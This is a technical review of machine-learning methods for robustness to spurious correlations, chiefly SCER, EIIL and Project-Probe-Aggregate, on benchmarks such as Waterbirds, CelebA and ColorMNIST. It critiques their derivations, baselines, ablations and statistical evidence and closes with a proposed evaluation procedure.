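1. Train a reference classifier $f$, usually by ERM, and freeze it.
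2. Give each training example $i$ a probability $q_i$ of belonging to one of two "environments". Choose these probabilities to make the following quantity as large as possible in each environment:

$$\left|\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\frac1N\sum_i q_i\,\ell\big(w f(x_i),y_i\big)\right|_{w=1}.$$

3. Train a new classifier with a robust method, such as GroupDRO, that treats the inferred environments as known.

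The derivative measures how much the loss would change if all the scores were multiplied by a slightly larger number. If the classifier relies on the background, larger scores lower the loss where the background agrees with the class and raise it where the background disagrees. Creager and colleagues prove that if a classifier uses only the spurious feature, splitting the data by whether that feature agrees with the class violates their invariance condition as much as possible. On Waterbirds, one inferred environment contained mostly the majority groups and the other mostly the minority groups.

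Using these environments as domains would break the formula for the spurious direction, because they don't correspond to backgrounds. In the running example, the first environment's mean minus the second's is (0, 3) for waterbirds but (0, −3) for landbirds, so the average is zero. The absolute values in SCER's main definition would restore (0, 3), but they would also turn the two class differences, (2, 3) and (2, −3), into a core direction of (2, 3), so SCER would reward reliance on the background. With two classes, swapping the environment labels in one of them before computing any means fixes this, because waterbirds in the first environment and landbirds in the second then both count as "water". Park and colleagues do not specify which labels they passed to SCER.

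With GroupDRO as the last step, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7% on Waterbirds and from 61.6% to 67.0% on CivilComments, compared with 84.6% and 69.8% when using the true group labels. Instead of group labels, EIIL relies on the reference classifier having learned the spurious cue. Creager and colleagues tested this on ColorMNIST by changing the share of wrong class labels. When more than 20% were wrong, colour predicted the label better than shape did, and EIIL matched or beat a method that was given the environments. With fewer than 10% wrong, the reference classifier learned shape instead, and EIIL failed. On Waterbirds, EIIL worked better with a partly trained reference classifier, probably because a fully trained one makes almost no mistakes on its training data.

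### How wrong labels change the directions

Suppose that each domain label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of everything else. Let $\pi$ be the share of waterbirds that are on water, so that a share $\tilde\pi=\pi(1-\varepsilon)+(1-\pi)\varepsilon$ carries the label "water". The means of the labelled groups are then mixtures:

$$\tilde\mu(+,W)=(1-a)\,\mu(+,W)+a\,\mu(+,L),\qquad a=\frac{(1-\pi)\,\varepsilon}{\tilde\pi},$$

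$$\tilde\mu(+,L)=b\,\mu(+,W)+(1-b)\,\mu(+,L),\qquad b=\frac{\pi\,\varepsilon}{1-\tilde\pi}.$$

Here $a$ is the share of pictures labelled "water" that are really on land, and $b$ is the share labelled "land" that are really on water. Subtracting the two lines gives

$$\tilde\mu(+,W)-\tilde\mu(+,L)=(1-a-b)\,\big[\mu(+,W)-\mu(+,L)\big].$$

The difference keeps its direction and becomes shorter. If landbirds are on land as often as waterbirds are on water, $a$ and $b$ trade places for them and the factor is the same, so the spurious direction shrinks to $(1-a-b)\,\Delta_{\text{spur}}$. The core direction gets longer and turns. Under additivity, it becomes

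$$\tilde\Delta_{\text{core}}=\Delta_{\text{core}}+(b-a)\,\Delta_{\text{spur}},$$

because mislabelled majority pictures bring the usual background into the groups that should lack it. In the running example at 95% agreement:

| Wrong domain labels | Spurious direction | Core direction | Angular error of the core direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (0, 3) | (2, 0) | 0° |
| 1% | (0, 2.52) | (2, 0.48) | 14° |
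| 5% | (0, 1.49) | (2, 1.49) | 37° |
| 10% | (0, 0.95) | (2, 2.02) | 45° |
| 30% | (0, 0.26) | (2, 2.61) | 53° |

Even 5% wrong group labels do considerable damage, because the minority groups are so small. At that rate, a waterbird labelled "land" is as likely to be a mislabelled picture on water as a real one on land. A projection depends only on the angle of the spurious direction, so with unlimited data it would be unaffected. With limited data, wrong labels make the estimated vector shorter and so harder to tell from noise. In the extended example, 5% wrong labels raise the angular error of the spurious direction from 50 to about 60 degrees. In SCER, the spurious penalty still discourages reliance on the background, but more weakly, and the core reward begins to favour the background.

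Labels inferred from a classifier's mistakes have systematic errors. The ERM head of the running example at 95% agreement uses both the bird and the background, so the waterbirds it misclassifies tend to look less like waterbirds and to be on land more often. If we assume that the correctly classified waterbirds and the misclassified landbirds are on water, the estimated spurious direction is (1.14, 2.37), which is 26 degrees off towards the bird. Penalizing this direction would discourage the head from using the bird, however much data there was. The inferred labels are 94% correct, but labelling every waterbird "water" and every landbird "land" would be 95% correct and would leave both minority groups empty.

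### SCER on inferred domains

Park and colleagues combined EIIL with SCER on a version of ColorMNIST where colour agrees with the label for 80% of examples in one half of the training data and 90% in the other. They report average test accuracy, not worst-group accuracy, at two levels of agreement between the inferred and actual groups.

| Method | Over 95% agreement | About 70% agreement |
|---|---|---|
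| EIIL with invariant risk minimisation | 58.5 ± 1.8% | 53.7 ± 2.1% |
| EIIL with GroupDRO | 68.2 ± 7.0% | 54.6 ± 5.9% |
| EIIL with SCER | 72.6 ± 5.5% | 65.1 ± 2.8% |

Invariant risk minimisation, which Creager and colleagues used in the last step of EIIL on this dataset, looks for features for which the same classifier head is best in every environment. At over 95% agreement, SCER's lead over GroupDRO is weak evidence because it is smaller than the standard deviation of either method, but its 10.5-point lead at 70% is more convincing. The average is a harder test here than on most benchmarks because colour disagrees with the label in about 90% of test images. It can still hide a large difference between the two minority groups.

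If the wrong labels were random and the overall colour agreement were 85%, then by the formulas above the spurious direction would keep 76% of its length at 95% label accuracy and 22% at 70%. The core direction would contain 0.22 times the spurious direction at 95% accuracy and 0.64 times at 70%. SCER's lead at 70% is therefore surprising, and these results do not show which of its two terms produces it.

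The baselines may also be weak. Creager and colleagues reported 68.4% for EIIL with invariant risk minimisation on their ColorMNIST benchmark, about ten points more than Park and colleagues obtained. Park and colleagues also list no validation images for this dataset, so it is unclear how they tuned the methods.

### Project-Probe-Aggregate

Image-text models such as CLIP are another source of information. CLIP's image and text encoders are trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, so the embedding of "a photo of a waterbird" provides some information about the class direction without any labelled pictures. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses such text embeddings to build a reference classifier that relies on the background more than an ordinary one would. The method keeps the image encoder frozen and trains only linear layers.

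**Project.** Put the text embeddings of the class names into the rows of a matrix $Z$, and remove their span from every image embedding with

$$\Pi=I-Z^\top(ZZ^\top)^{-1}Z.$$

The next step is to train a linear classifier to predict the class from what is left, with a correction for class frequencies. The projection here removes an estimate of the core directions, the opposite of what the projections in the previous section do. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in a linear regression model, the weight on the spurious feature rises if that feature correlates positively with the removed part of the class signal after accounting for the remaining features.

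The probe is a new linear classifier trained on the original embeddings to predict each example's pseudo-group. Each class has two pseudo-groups, the training examples that the biased classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. Training adds $\tau\ln\hat\beta_g$ to each group's score, where $\hat\beta_g$ is the group's share of the data and $\tau$ is close to 1. This keeps the probe from giving groups low scores merely because they are small.

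The aggregation step adds the weight vectors of the two pseudo-groups in each class. This produces an ordinary head with one weight vector per class, so the model can classify a new picture without a group label.

In the last step, under the Gaussian model with the true groups, a shared covariance and $\tau=1$, the difference between the two summed weight vectors is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_{\text{core}}$ (own calculation). In the running example, this is the ideal head, (1, 0). With correlated noise, it can give the background a negative weight, as the earlier comparison with LISA showed.

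Zhu and colleagues make the stronger claim that the aggregated classifier has the lowest possible average error over equally weighted groups. The best rule adds up the frequency-corrected probabilities of a class's groups, while aggregation adds up their logarithms. The proof has a gap because it treats these two sums as proportional. For example, if the corrected probabilities are 0.60 and 0.01 for the two waterbird groups and 0.20 and 0.19 for the two landbird groups, the sums of probabilities favour waterbird, 0.61 to 0.39, but the sums of logarithms favour landbird (own calculation). The method may still work well, but the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

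On Waterbirds with a CLIP ResNet-50, the biased classifier's errors included 80.4% of the waterbirds on land, and 44.3% of the examples in the flagged group belonged there. The errors of an ordinary classifier, as used by an earlier method called JTT, included 78.6% of them with a precision of 24.1%. Worst-group accuracies with the same encoder were:

| Training of the linear head | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
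|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 7.9% | 11.9% | 75.4% |
| GroupDRO with true labels | 75.1% | 84.1% | 83.2% |
| Full method without the projection | 81.6% | 70.0% | 89.2% |
| Full method without the frequency correction | 54.4% | 29.4% | 86.2% |
| Full method | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| Probing and aggregating with true labels | 86.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

Using the inferred groups gives results within 2.5 points of using the true ones on all three datasets. The projection helps most on CelebA, and the frequency correction is essential on Waterbirds and CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 93.5% with ERM to 88.3% with the method. With a larger CLIP encoder, the method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 87.2%, compared with 88.2% for a competing method that uses no training group labels.

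Zhu and colleagues randomly reassigned pseudo-group labels within each class and found that worst-group accuracy stayed high when the noise was below 10%. The method assumes that the text encoder has learned the classes, which they note may not be true for X-rays of a specific illness. The projection could also remove part of the cue if the text embedding of "waterbird" already contains some water.

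### Directions from text

Text can also supply the spurious direction. For each class, we subtract the embeddings of a pair of prompts such as "a waterbird on water" and "a waterbird on land", then average the differences over the classes. This requires a name for the cue but no group labels, and it works even if a group is empty. It assumes that the difference between two caption embeddings points in the same direction as the difference between the corresponding image embeddings. If the two directions are 30 degrees apart, projecting out the text direction leaves half the length of the true spurious direction. A small labelled sample is enough to estimate how much the scores still depend on the cue.

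Zhu and colleagues include a method of this family, Orth-Cali, which removes biased directions from the text embeddings that serve as CLIP's class weights. With the ResNet-50 encoder, it raised worst-group accuracy from 54.2% to 74.0% on Waterbirds and from 55.0% to 82.2% on CelebA, compared with unmodified prompts. It made no difference on MetaShift, and average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.4% to 78.7%. Simply adding the domain to the prompts lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 46.4% with this encoder, but raised it on CelebA from 27.0% to 66.9% with the larger one. These results suggest that the text encoder's representation of a cue is not reliable enough to use unchecked.

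Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Foundation Model Group Robustness with Auxiliary Sentence Embeddings*, describe *DoubleCCA*, which enriches CLIP's text embeddings with those of a separate, larger sentence model and does not estimate a cue direction. It twice applies canonical correlation analysis, which finds linear projections of two sets of vectors that correlate as strongly as possible. The first pass maps the two kinds of text embedding into a common space because, as the preprint *DoubleCCA* (2024) notes, their dimensions may differ. The second reconstructs features that fit the image embeddings. In place of group labels, the method relies on the assumption that richer descriptions of a class depend less on its usual surroundings. Lyu and colleagues report better performance and robustness than existing methods, but a description of waterbirds that mentions lakes could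 strengthen the association between the birds and water.

"Without group labels" usually refers to the training set only. Zhu and colleagues selected their models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, and Creager and colleagues tuned on the same measure for CivilComments, so both needed group labels for their validation data. A team with such a validation set could estimate the directions from it. The Waterbirds validation set in the extended example has balanced backgrounds, so it would give a spurious direction with noise of length 3.1, compared with 3.5 for the fully labelled training set (own calculation). The team would have to set aside some of the validation pictures for choosing the model.

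## What the experiments show

Park and colleagues published SCER at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and released their code. SCER has the highest worst-group accuracy in their tables on all six benchmarks, tied with one other method on CelebA. On the standard version of each benchmark, it leads the strongest competitor by less than one point, so small differences in training and tuning could account for the lead. We calculated the standard errors, differences and averages over datasets in this section ourselves.

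### Training and tuning

SCER trains all the layers of a pretrained ResNet-50 for images and a pretrained BERT for text. Training takes 5,000 steps on Waterbirds, MetaShift and ColorMNIST, and 30,000 on CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. Park and colleagues chose the settings by random search, which for SCER on images covered the learning rate, the batch size, GroupDRO's step size $\eta$ and the strengths of the two penalty terms, each between 0 and 1. They kept the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy, trained three times with different random seeds, and reported the mean and standard deviation.

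SCER uses group labels both to train and to choose the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy. The second use can matter more than the choice of method. Yang and colleagues compared rules for choosing a checkpoint on six datasets. Choosing by average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy that was, on average, 15.0 points below the best available, and 18.6 points below it on CelebA. Choosing by worst-class accuracy, which needs no domain labels, reduced the gap to 1.8 points on average and 5.0 on CelebA.

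In ColorMNIST, the validation set has a much larger share of rare examples than the training set. Its 10,000 images are balanced by colour and class, so each group should have about 2,500. The smallest training group has 138 images when colour and class agree 99% of the time. Few real projects could use such a balanced validation set to choose their checkpoints.

Park and colleagues took many of the competing results from earlier papers. For Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, all of them come from the benchmark of Yang and colleagues or from the papers that introduced the methods. For MetaShift and MultiNLI, Park and colleagues ran only two of the competing methods themselves, ElRep and PDE (progressive data expansion, which trains on a balanced subset first and then adds the rest). They ran every method themselves on ColorMNIST.

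ElRep and PDE did poorly in these new runs. On MetaShift, ElRep reached 72.1% accuracy on the worst group and PDE 78.1%, while ERM reached 82.6%. ElRep was probably poorly tuned here. It adds two penalties to GroupDRO, which reached 85.6%, and the search allowed penalty strengths close to zero, so a thorough search should have come close to the GroupDRO result.

### The penalty as published

The training loss is the GroupDRO loss plus $\lambda_{\text{spur}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{spur}}-\lambda_{\text{core}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{core}}$. For a head with one weight vector $\beta_j$ for each of $m$ classes, the spurious term is

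$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spur}}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\beta_j^\top\Delta_{\text{spur}}}{\sqrt{\beta_j^\top\Sigma\,\beta_j}},$$

and the core term has $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ in place of $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$. With a single weight vector, the spurious term would equal $s$. With two classes, however, the contributions of the two vectors tend to cancel.

The ERM head of the running example can be written as two weight vectors, (1, 1.5) for waterbirds and (−1, −1.5) for landbirds. The first contributes 2.50 to the sum and the second −2.50, so the spurious term is zero even though the head relies heavily on the background. The term would stay at zero for any feature extractor, and its gradient moves both weight vectors by the same amount in the same direction, which leaves every prediction unchanged (own calculation).

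In practice, a head starts from random weights, so its two vectors are not exact opposites. But cross-entropy moves them by equal and opposite amounts at each step, which brings them closer to being opposites. The released code may also differ from the formula. Anyone who implements SCER for two classes should replace the average with the reliance of the difference $\beta_1-\beta_2$, and square it or take its absolute value so that the penalty doesn't reward negative reliance.

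### Results on the six benchmarks

This table compares SCER with the strongest competitor in Park and colleagues' complete appendix tables. The last column shows SCER's lead divided by the standard error of the difference between the two methods' averages, each taken over three runs.

| Dataset | SCER, worst group | Strongest competitor | Lead | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.2 ± 0.2% | DFR, 91.0 ± 0.3% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
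| CelebA | 91.4 ± 0.1% | ElRep, 91.4 ± 1.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MetaShift | 86.7 ± 0.8% | MMD, 85.9 ± 0.7% | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| ColorMNIST, 80% agreement | 73.6 ± 0.2% | Reweighting, 73.4 ± 0.1% | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| CivilComments | 74.0 ± 1.0% | LISA, 73.7 ± 0.3% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| MultiNLI | 76.8 ± 0.5% | GroupDRO, 76.0 ± 0.7% | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the head on group-balanced data. Reweighting gives rare examples a larger weight in the loss. The lead is larger than both standard deviations only on MultiNLI, and only slightly. With three runs of each method, a difference would have to reach about 2.8 standard errors for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and none of the six differences is that large.

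The leads look larger in the main tables of Park and colleagues because those tables leave out methods that don't use group labels throughout training and validation. Leaving out DFR, for example, increases the lead on Waterbirds from 0.2 to 0.9 points.

The standard deviations also don't include the error from a limited test set, because all the runs use the same test images. If the Waterbirds test set has the same proportions as the validation set, it contains about 640 waterbirds on land. An accuracy of 91.2% on them would then have a standard error of 1.1 points, and a lead of 0.2 points would be a difference of about one image. In MetaShift, the standard error would be 2.3 points even if the 874 test images were evenly divided among the four groups. Two methods tested on the same images share part of this error, so the uncertainty in their difference may be smaller.

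SCER appears more consistent across datasets than the other methods. A different method comes second on each dataset, and most of them do badly on at least one other. DFR nearly matches SCER on Waterbirds but reaches only 67.3% on ColorMNIST and 68.5% on MultiNLI. ElRep ties with SCER on CelebA but reaches 46.5% on ColorMNIST. SCER's worst-group accuracy averages 82.3% over the six datasets, compared with 79.9% for the best competitors, LISA and class-balanced loss.

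Accuracy on the worst group improves, but average accuracy is lower than with ERM by 2.4 points on CelebA, 3.7 on CivilComments and 0.5 on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, average accuracy is 8.0 points higher, but half of the test pictures lack the usual combination of bird and background, so relying on the background does not help the average as it would on data like the training set.

### Stronger correlations in ColorMNIST

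The clearest evidence for SCER comes from ColorMNIST when colour agrees with the label in at least 95% of training examples. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Agreement in training | GroupDRO | Strongest other competitor | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73.1 ± 0.1% | Reweighting, 73.4 ± 0.1% | 73.6 ± 0.2% |
| 90% | 72.7 ± 0.3% | LISA, 72.9 ± 0.2% | 73.0 ± 0.1% |
| 95% | 70.7 ± 0.2% | LISA, 71.4 ± 0.6% | 72.8 ± 0.3% |
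| 99% | 38.7 ± 0.8% | PDE, 47.5 ± 8.9% | 56.0 ± 2.2% |

At 80% and 90%, hardly any room for improvement remains below the 75% limit set by the wrong labels. At 95%, SCER leads LISA by 3.6 standard errors. At 99%, it leads PDE by 8.5 points, but PDE's results vary so much between runs that this is only 1.6 standard errors. Its lead over GroupDRO is 17.3 points, or nearly 13 standard errors. This comparison is also more informative, because SCER is GroupDRO with two extra terms.

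Park and colleagues do not report reweighting or class-balanced loss at 99%, although both were competitive at 80%. SCER also leads by a wide margin when one group has no training examples. Both results come from a synthetic dataset with a single, simple cue. No other benchmark tests whether the advantage holds for an equally strong correlation in real photographs or text.

### How good is the GroupDRO baseline?

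On Waterbirds, Park and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 78.6% for GroupDRO, a figure they take from the benchmark of Yang and colleagues. Other papers covered earlier report much higher accuracy for GroupDRO, with 84.6% in Creager and colleagues, 87.3% in Mahajan and colleagues, and 90.8% in Wang and colleagues. The setups differ, but this 12-point range is far larger than SCER's lead in any of its six main comparisons. Replacing the 78.6% with about 90.7% would remove more than half of SCER's average lead over GroupDRO across the six datasets.

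Tuning probably explains much of this range. For GroupDRO, Park and colleagues searched over $\eta$ and the general settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, but not weight decay, which matters a great deal for GroupDRO unless training stops early. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) searched over weight decay, the learning rate and an adjustment that makes GroupDRO put more weight on small groups. They also stopped training at the checkpoint with the best worst-group validation accuracy.

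Park and colleagues compare SCER with this early-stopped version in an appendix, using the setup of Izmailov and colleagues:

| Dataset | Early-stopped GroupDRO | SCER |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.7 ± 0.6% | 91.7 ± 0.1% |
| CelebA | 90.6 ± 1.6% | 91.9 ± 0.3% |
| MultiNLI | 73.5% | 77.9% |
| CivilComments, coarse version | 80.4% | 82.9% |

This is a fairer comparison for Waterbirds, and SCER still leads on all four datasets. The GroupDRO figures are again taken from published work, so differences in code or hardware could contribute to the gaps. On CelebA, the lead of 1.3 points is smaller than GroupDRO's standard deviation, and the text results have no standard deviations. The largest lead, on MultiNLI, depends on an unusually weak baseline. The main tables list 76.0% for GroupDRO on that dataset, and the GroupDRO network of Wang and colleagues reached 78.4%, higher than either SCER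 result.

### Retraining only the head

DFR is a much simpler alternative. After ordinary training, it discards the head and fits a logistic regression to predict the class from the embeddings of held-out examples, with the same number from each group. It repeats the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averages the weights to make the result more stable.

Izmailov and colleagues used DFR to test whether GroupDRO learns better features or only a better head. On Waterbirds, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% with its original head, and early-stopped GroupDRO had 90.6%. With retrained heads, ERM had 91.1% and GroupDRO 90.0%. On all six datasets, including CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, ERM with a retrained head was within one or two points of the robust methods. Retraining did not improve the best GroupDRO models, because their heads were already nearly optimal, except in one case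 where the validation data came from later years than the training data.

SCER might differ, because its penalty is meant to change the features too. Retraining the heads of SCER and GroupDRO networks on the same data would test this. If SCER still outperformed GroupDRO, its features would be better for the task. If the lead disappeared, it would have come mainly from a better head, which DFR can produce with less computation. Park and colleagues do not report this test.

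They raise two objections to DFR. The first is that it needs balanced, group-labelled validation data. This is a real drawback, but SCER also uses group-labelled validation data to choose its settings and checkpoints. DFR trains on this data, so its advantage on Waterbirds may come partly from the additional waterbirds on land in the validation set.

The second objection is that retraining the head cannot help when ordinary training has not learned the core features. Yang and colleagues' results support this for some datasets. Balancing the data used to train the head raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets they classify as having spurious correlations and by 11.9 points on those with class imbalance, but did not raise it on those with attribute imbalance. Balancing the data used to learn the features raised it by 1.1 points on the datasets with attribute imbalance, a category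 in which they include MultiNLI. In Park and colleagues' tables, DFR improves on ERM by only 1.7 points on MultiNLI, while GroupDRO improves on ERM by 9.2 points. Izmailov and colleagues found a much smaller difference on MultiNLI after retraining the head, so the evidence is mixed.

Waterbirds is a poor test of whether a method learns better features. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and retrained only the head on the Waterbirds validation set. The model reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy, although its feature extractor had never trained on Waterbirds. When they trained the extractor on Waterbirds in the ordinary way before retraining the head, worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%, higher than either SCER result with the same architecture.

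A better pretrained network helps even more. With ConvNeXt Large, an image network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, DFR reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. It reached 94% on Waterbirds even without training the extractor on that dataset. The larger ImageNet includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes, which probably explains much of this.

These larger networks date from 2022, and Park and colleagues tested SCER only on ResNet-50 and BERT. We have not checked whether anyone has independently replicated the SCER results, compared SCER with its competitors under equal tuning, or tested it on larger current models.

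### The ablations

An ablation removes one part of a method to see how much it contributes. Park and colleagues varied the strength of each penalty term while holding the other fixed. On ColorMNIST at 95% agreement, the worst-group accuracies were:

| Strength of the varied term | Core reward varied | Spurious penalty varied |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.6 ± 0.6% | 71.6 ± 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 72.2 ± 0.4% | 71.6 ± 0.3% |
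| 1 | 72.0 ± 0.2% | 72.8 ± 0.3% |

With neither term, accuracy was 70.7 ± 0.2%. Each term alone adds 0.9 points, and the best combination adds 2.1. This supports the claim that both terms help, although the spurious penalty has no effect at half strength and adds 1.2 points at full strength.

Park and colleagues do not say at what value they held each term fixed while varying the other. If both values had been 0.5 or 1, the two columns would include the same setting, with results 0.4 to 0.8 points apart. Either they used other values, or repeated sets of runs differ by that much, in which case most of the differences in the table are too small to interpret.

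On CelebA, the results do not show a benefit from the spurious penalty:

| Strength of the varied term | Core reward varied | Spurious penalty varied |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.1 ± 0.2% | 91.0 ± 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 91.4 ± 0.1% | 90.9 ± 0.7% |
| 1 | 90.9 ± 0.5% | 90.7 ± 0.1% |

Raising the spurious penalty from 0 to 1 lowers accuracy slightly, from 91.0% to 90.7%. Only the setting with neither term differs much from the others, with a worst-group accuracy of 89.0 ± 0.7%. But both accuracies and both standard deviations in this row match the GroupDRO result published by Yang and colleagues, so Park and colleagues probably copied it instead of running SCER's code with both strengths at zero.

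If so, the gain of about two points could come from a better-tuned GroupDRO. Either term alone produces nearly all of the gain, which is easier to explain if the runs share some other improvement than if the terms are responsible. On CelebA, Izmailov and colleagues report 90.6% for early-stopped GroupDRO, and Mahajan and colleagues report 91.0% for ordinary GroupDRO. A rerun with the strengths of both terms set to zero and everything else unchanged would show whether the terms cause the gain.

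Another ablation on ColorMNIST replaced the covariance-based norm in the penalty with the Euclidean norm. Worst-group accuracy fell from 72.8 ± 0.3% to 70.0 ± 0.4%, slightly worse than with no penalty. A plausible reason is that, with the Euclidean norm, doubling all the embeddings doubles the core reward, so the network can lower its loss without separating the classes any better. The covariance-based norm grows with the embeddings and cancels this effect. But a penalty on a different scale also needs different strengths, and Park and colleagues do not mention retuning them for the Euclidean norm.

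### The visual evidence

Park and colleagues use t-SNE plots to support the claim that SCER changes the features. These plots arrange high-dimensional points on a page so that close neighbours stay close. On Waterbirds, the ERM embeddings cluster by background. GroupDRO's clusters still separate the backgrounds within each class, while SCER's clusters mix them.

Such a plot can reveal a large change in the features, but the background can still be present when the clusters look mixed. In the extended running example, with 2,048 dimensions and a background effect of length 3, two random waterbirds are about 64.0 apart if they share a background and about 64.1 apart if they don't. A plot based on neighbours would therefore mix the backgrounds almost completely, yet a linear rule could identify them with 93% accuracy. The plot also doesn't show whether the head relies on the background, because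 the head can ignore a clearly separated background or rely on one that looks mixed.

A probe would test the claim about the features more directly. Izmailov and colleagues retrained the last layer to predict the background instead of the bird. On Waterbirds, the retrained layer of an ordinarily trained network predicted the background with 91.4% worst-group accuracy, and training had no consistent effect on how easy the background was to predict. On CelebA, gender became harder to predict during the training of many networks, even without any method against spurious cues. Any drop in probe accuracy in a SCER network should therefore be compared with the drop under ordinary training.

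Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the image regions that contribute most to a class score. In the examples from Park and colleagues, the ERM maps spread over the background, the GroupDRO maps cover part of the bird, and the SCER maps cover its head, body, wings and tail. Heat maps are useful for finding individual failures, but a few examples cannot show how often the background changes a prediction. For Waterbirds, counting the changed predictions in the cut-and-paste test described earlier would measure this. Heat maps also cannot separate cues that occupy the same place, such as the colour and shape of a digit.

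The third kind of figure shows the correlations between worst-group accuracy and the two penalty terms. Better tuning could produce the same correlations by improving all three quantities at once, so they do not show that lowering the spurious term raised worst-group accuracy. The CelebA ablation, where a stronger penalty did not help, is more direct evidence on that question.

### An evaluation to run

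A team deciding whether to use SCER can answer most of these questions on its own data.

1. **Set up a matched baseline.** Run the SCER code with both penalty strengths at zero, which makes it GroupDRO. Tune the learning rate, weight decay and stopping point with as many trials as SCER gets. Yang and colleagues used 16 random trials for each method. Include ERM as well.
2. **Use enough seeds.** If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, a reliable test for a one-point difference takes about eight runs of each method. At a standard deviation of 0.3, a difference of 0.2 points would take about 35.
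3. **Retrain every head.** Divide the group-labelled held-out data into three parts, one for choosing settings, one for retraining heads and one for the final test. Apply DFR to the ERM, GroupDRO and SCER networks, and compare the results before and after.
4. **Report every group.** Give the accuracy and the number of test examples for each group, along with the precision for each class. The worst group can change between methods. On CelebA, for example, the test set should contain about 180 blond men, so one more mistake changes their accuracy by about 0.55 points. SCER's standard deviation of 0.1 is too small for blond men to have been the worst group in all three runs, unless the results are rounded very unusually.
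5. **Measure reliance.** Apply the earlier procedure for $s$, $c$ and the offset $b$ to each network on the final test data, before and after retraining the head.

The measurements in the last step help explain a difference in accuracy. If SCER has a smaller $|s|$ than the matched GroupDRO network and a similar $c$, the penalty is working as intended. If $|s|$ is the same but $b$ is closer to zero, the improvement comes from a better decision threshold, which a team can adjust without SCER. If retraining the ERM network's head with DFR gives the same group errors as SCER, DFR can replace SCER and takes less compute, particularly for a team that already has a trained network.
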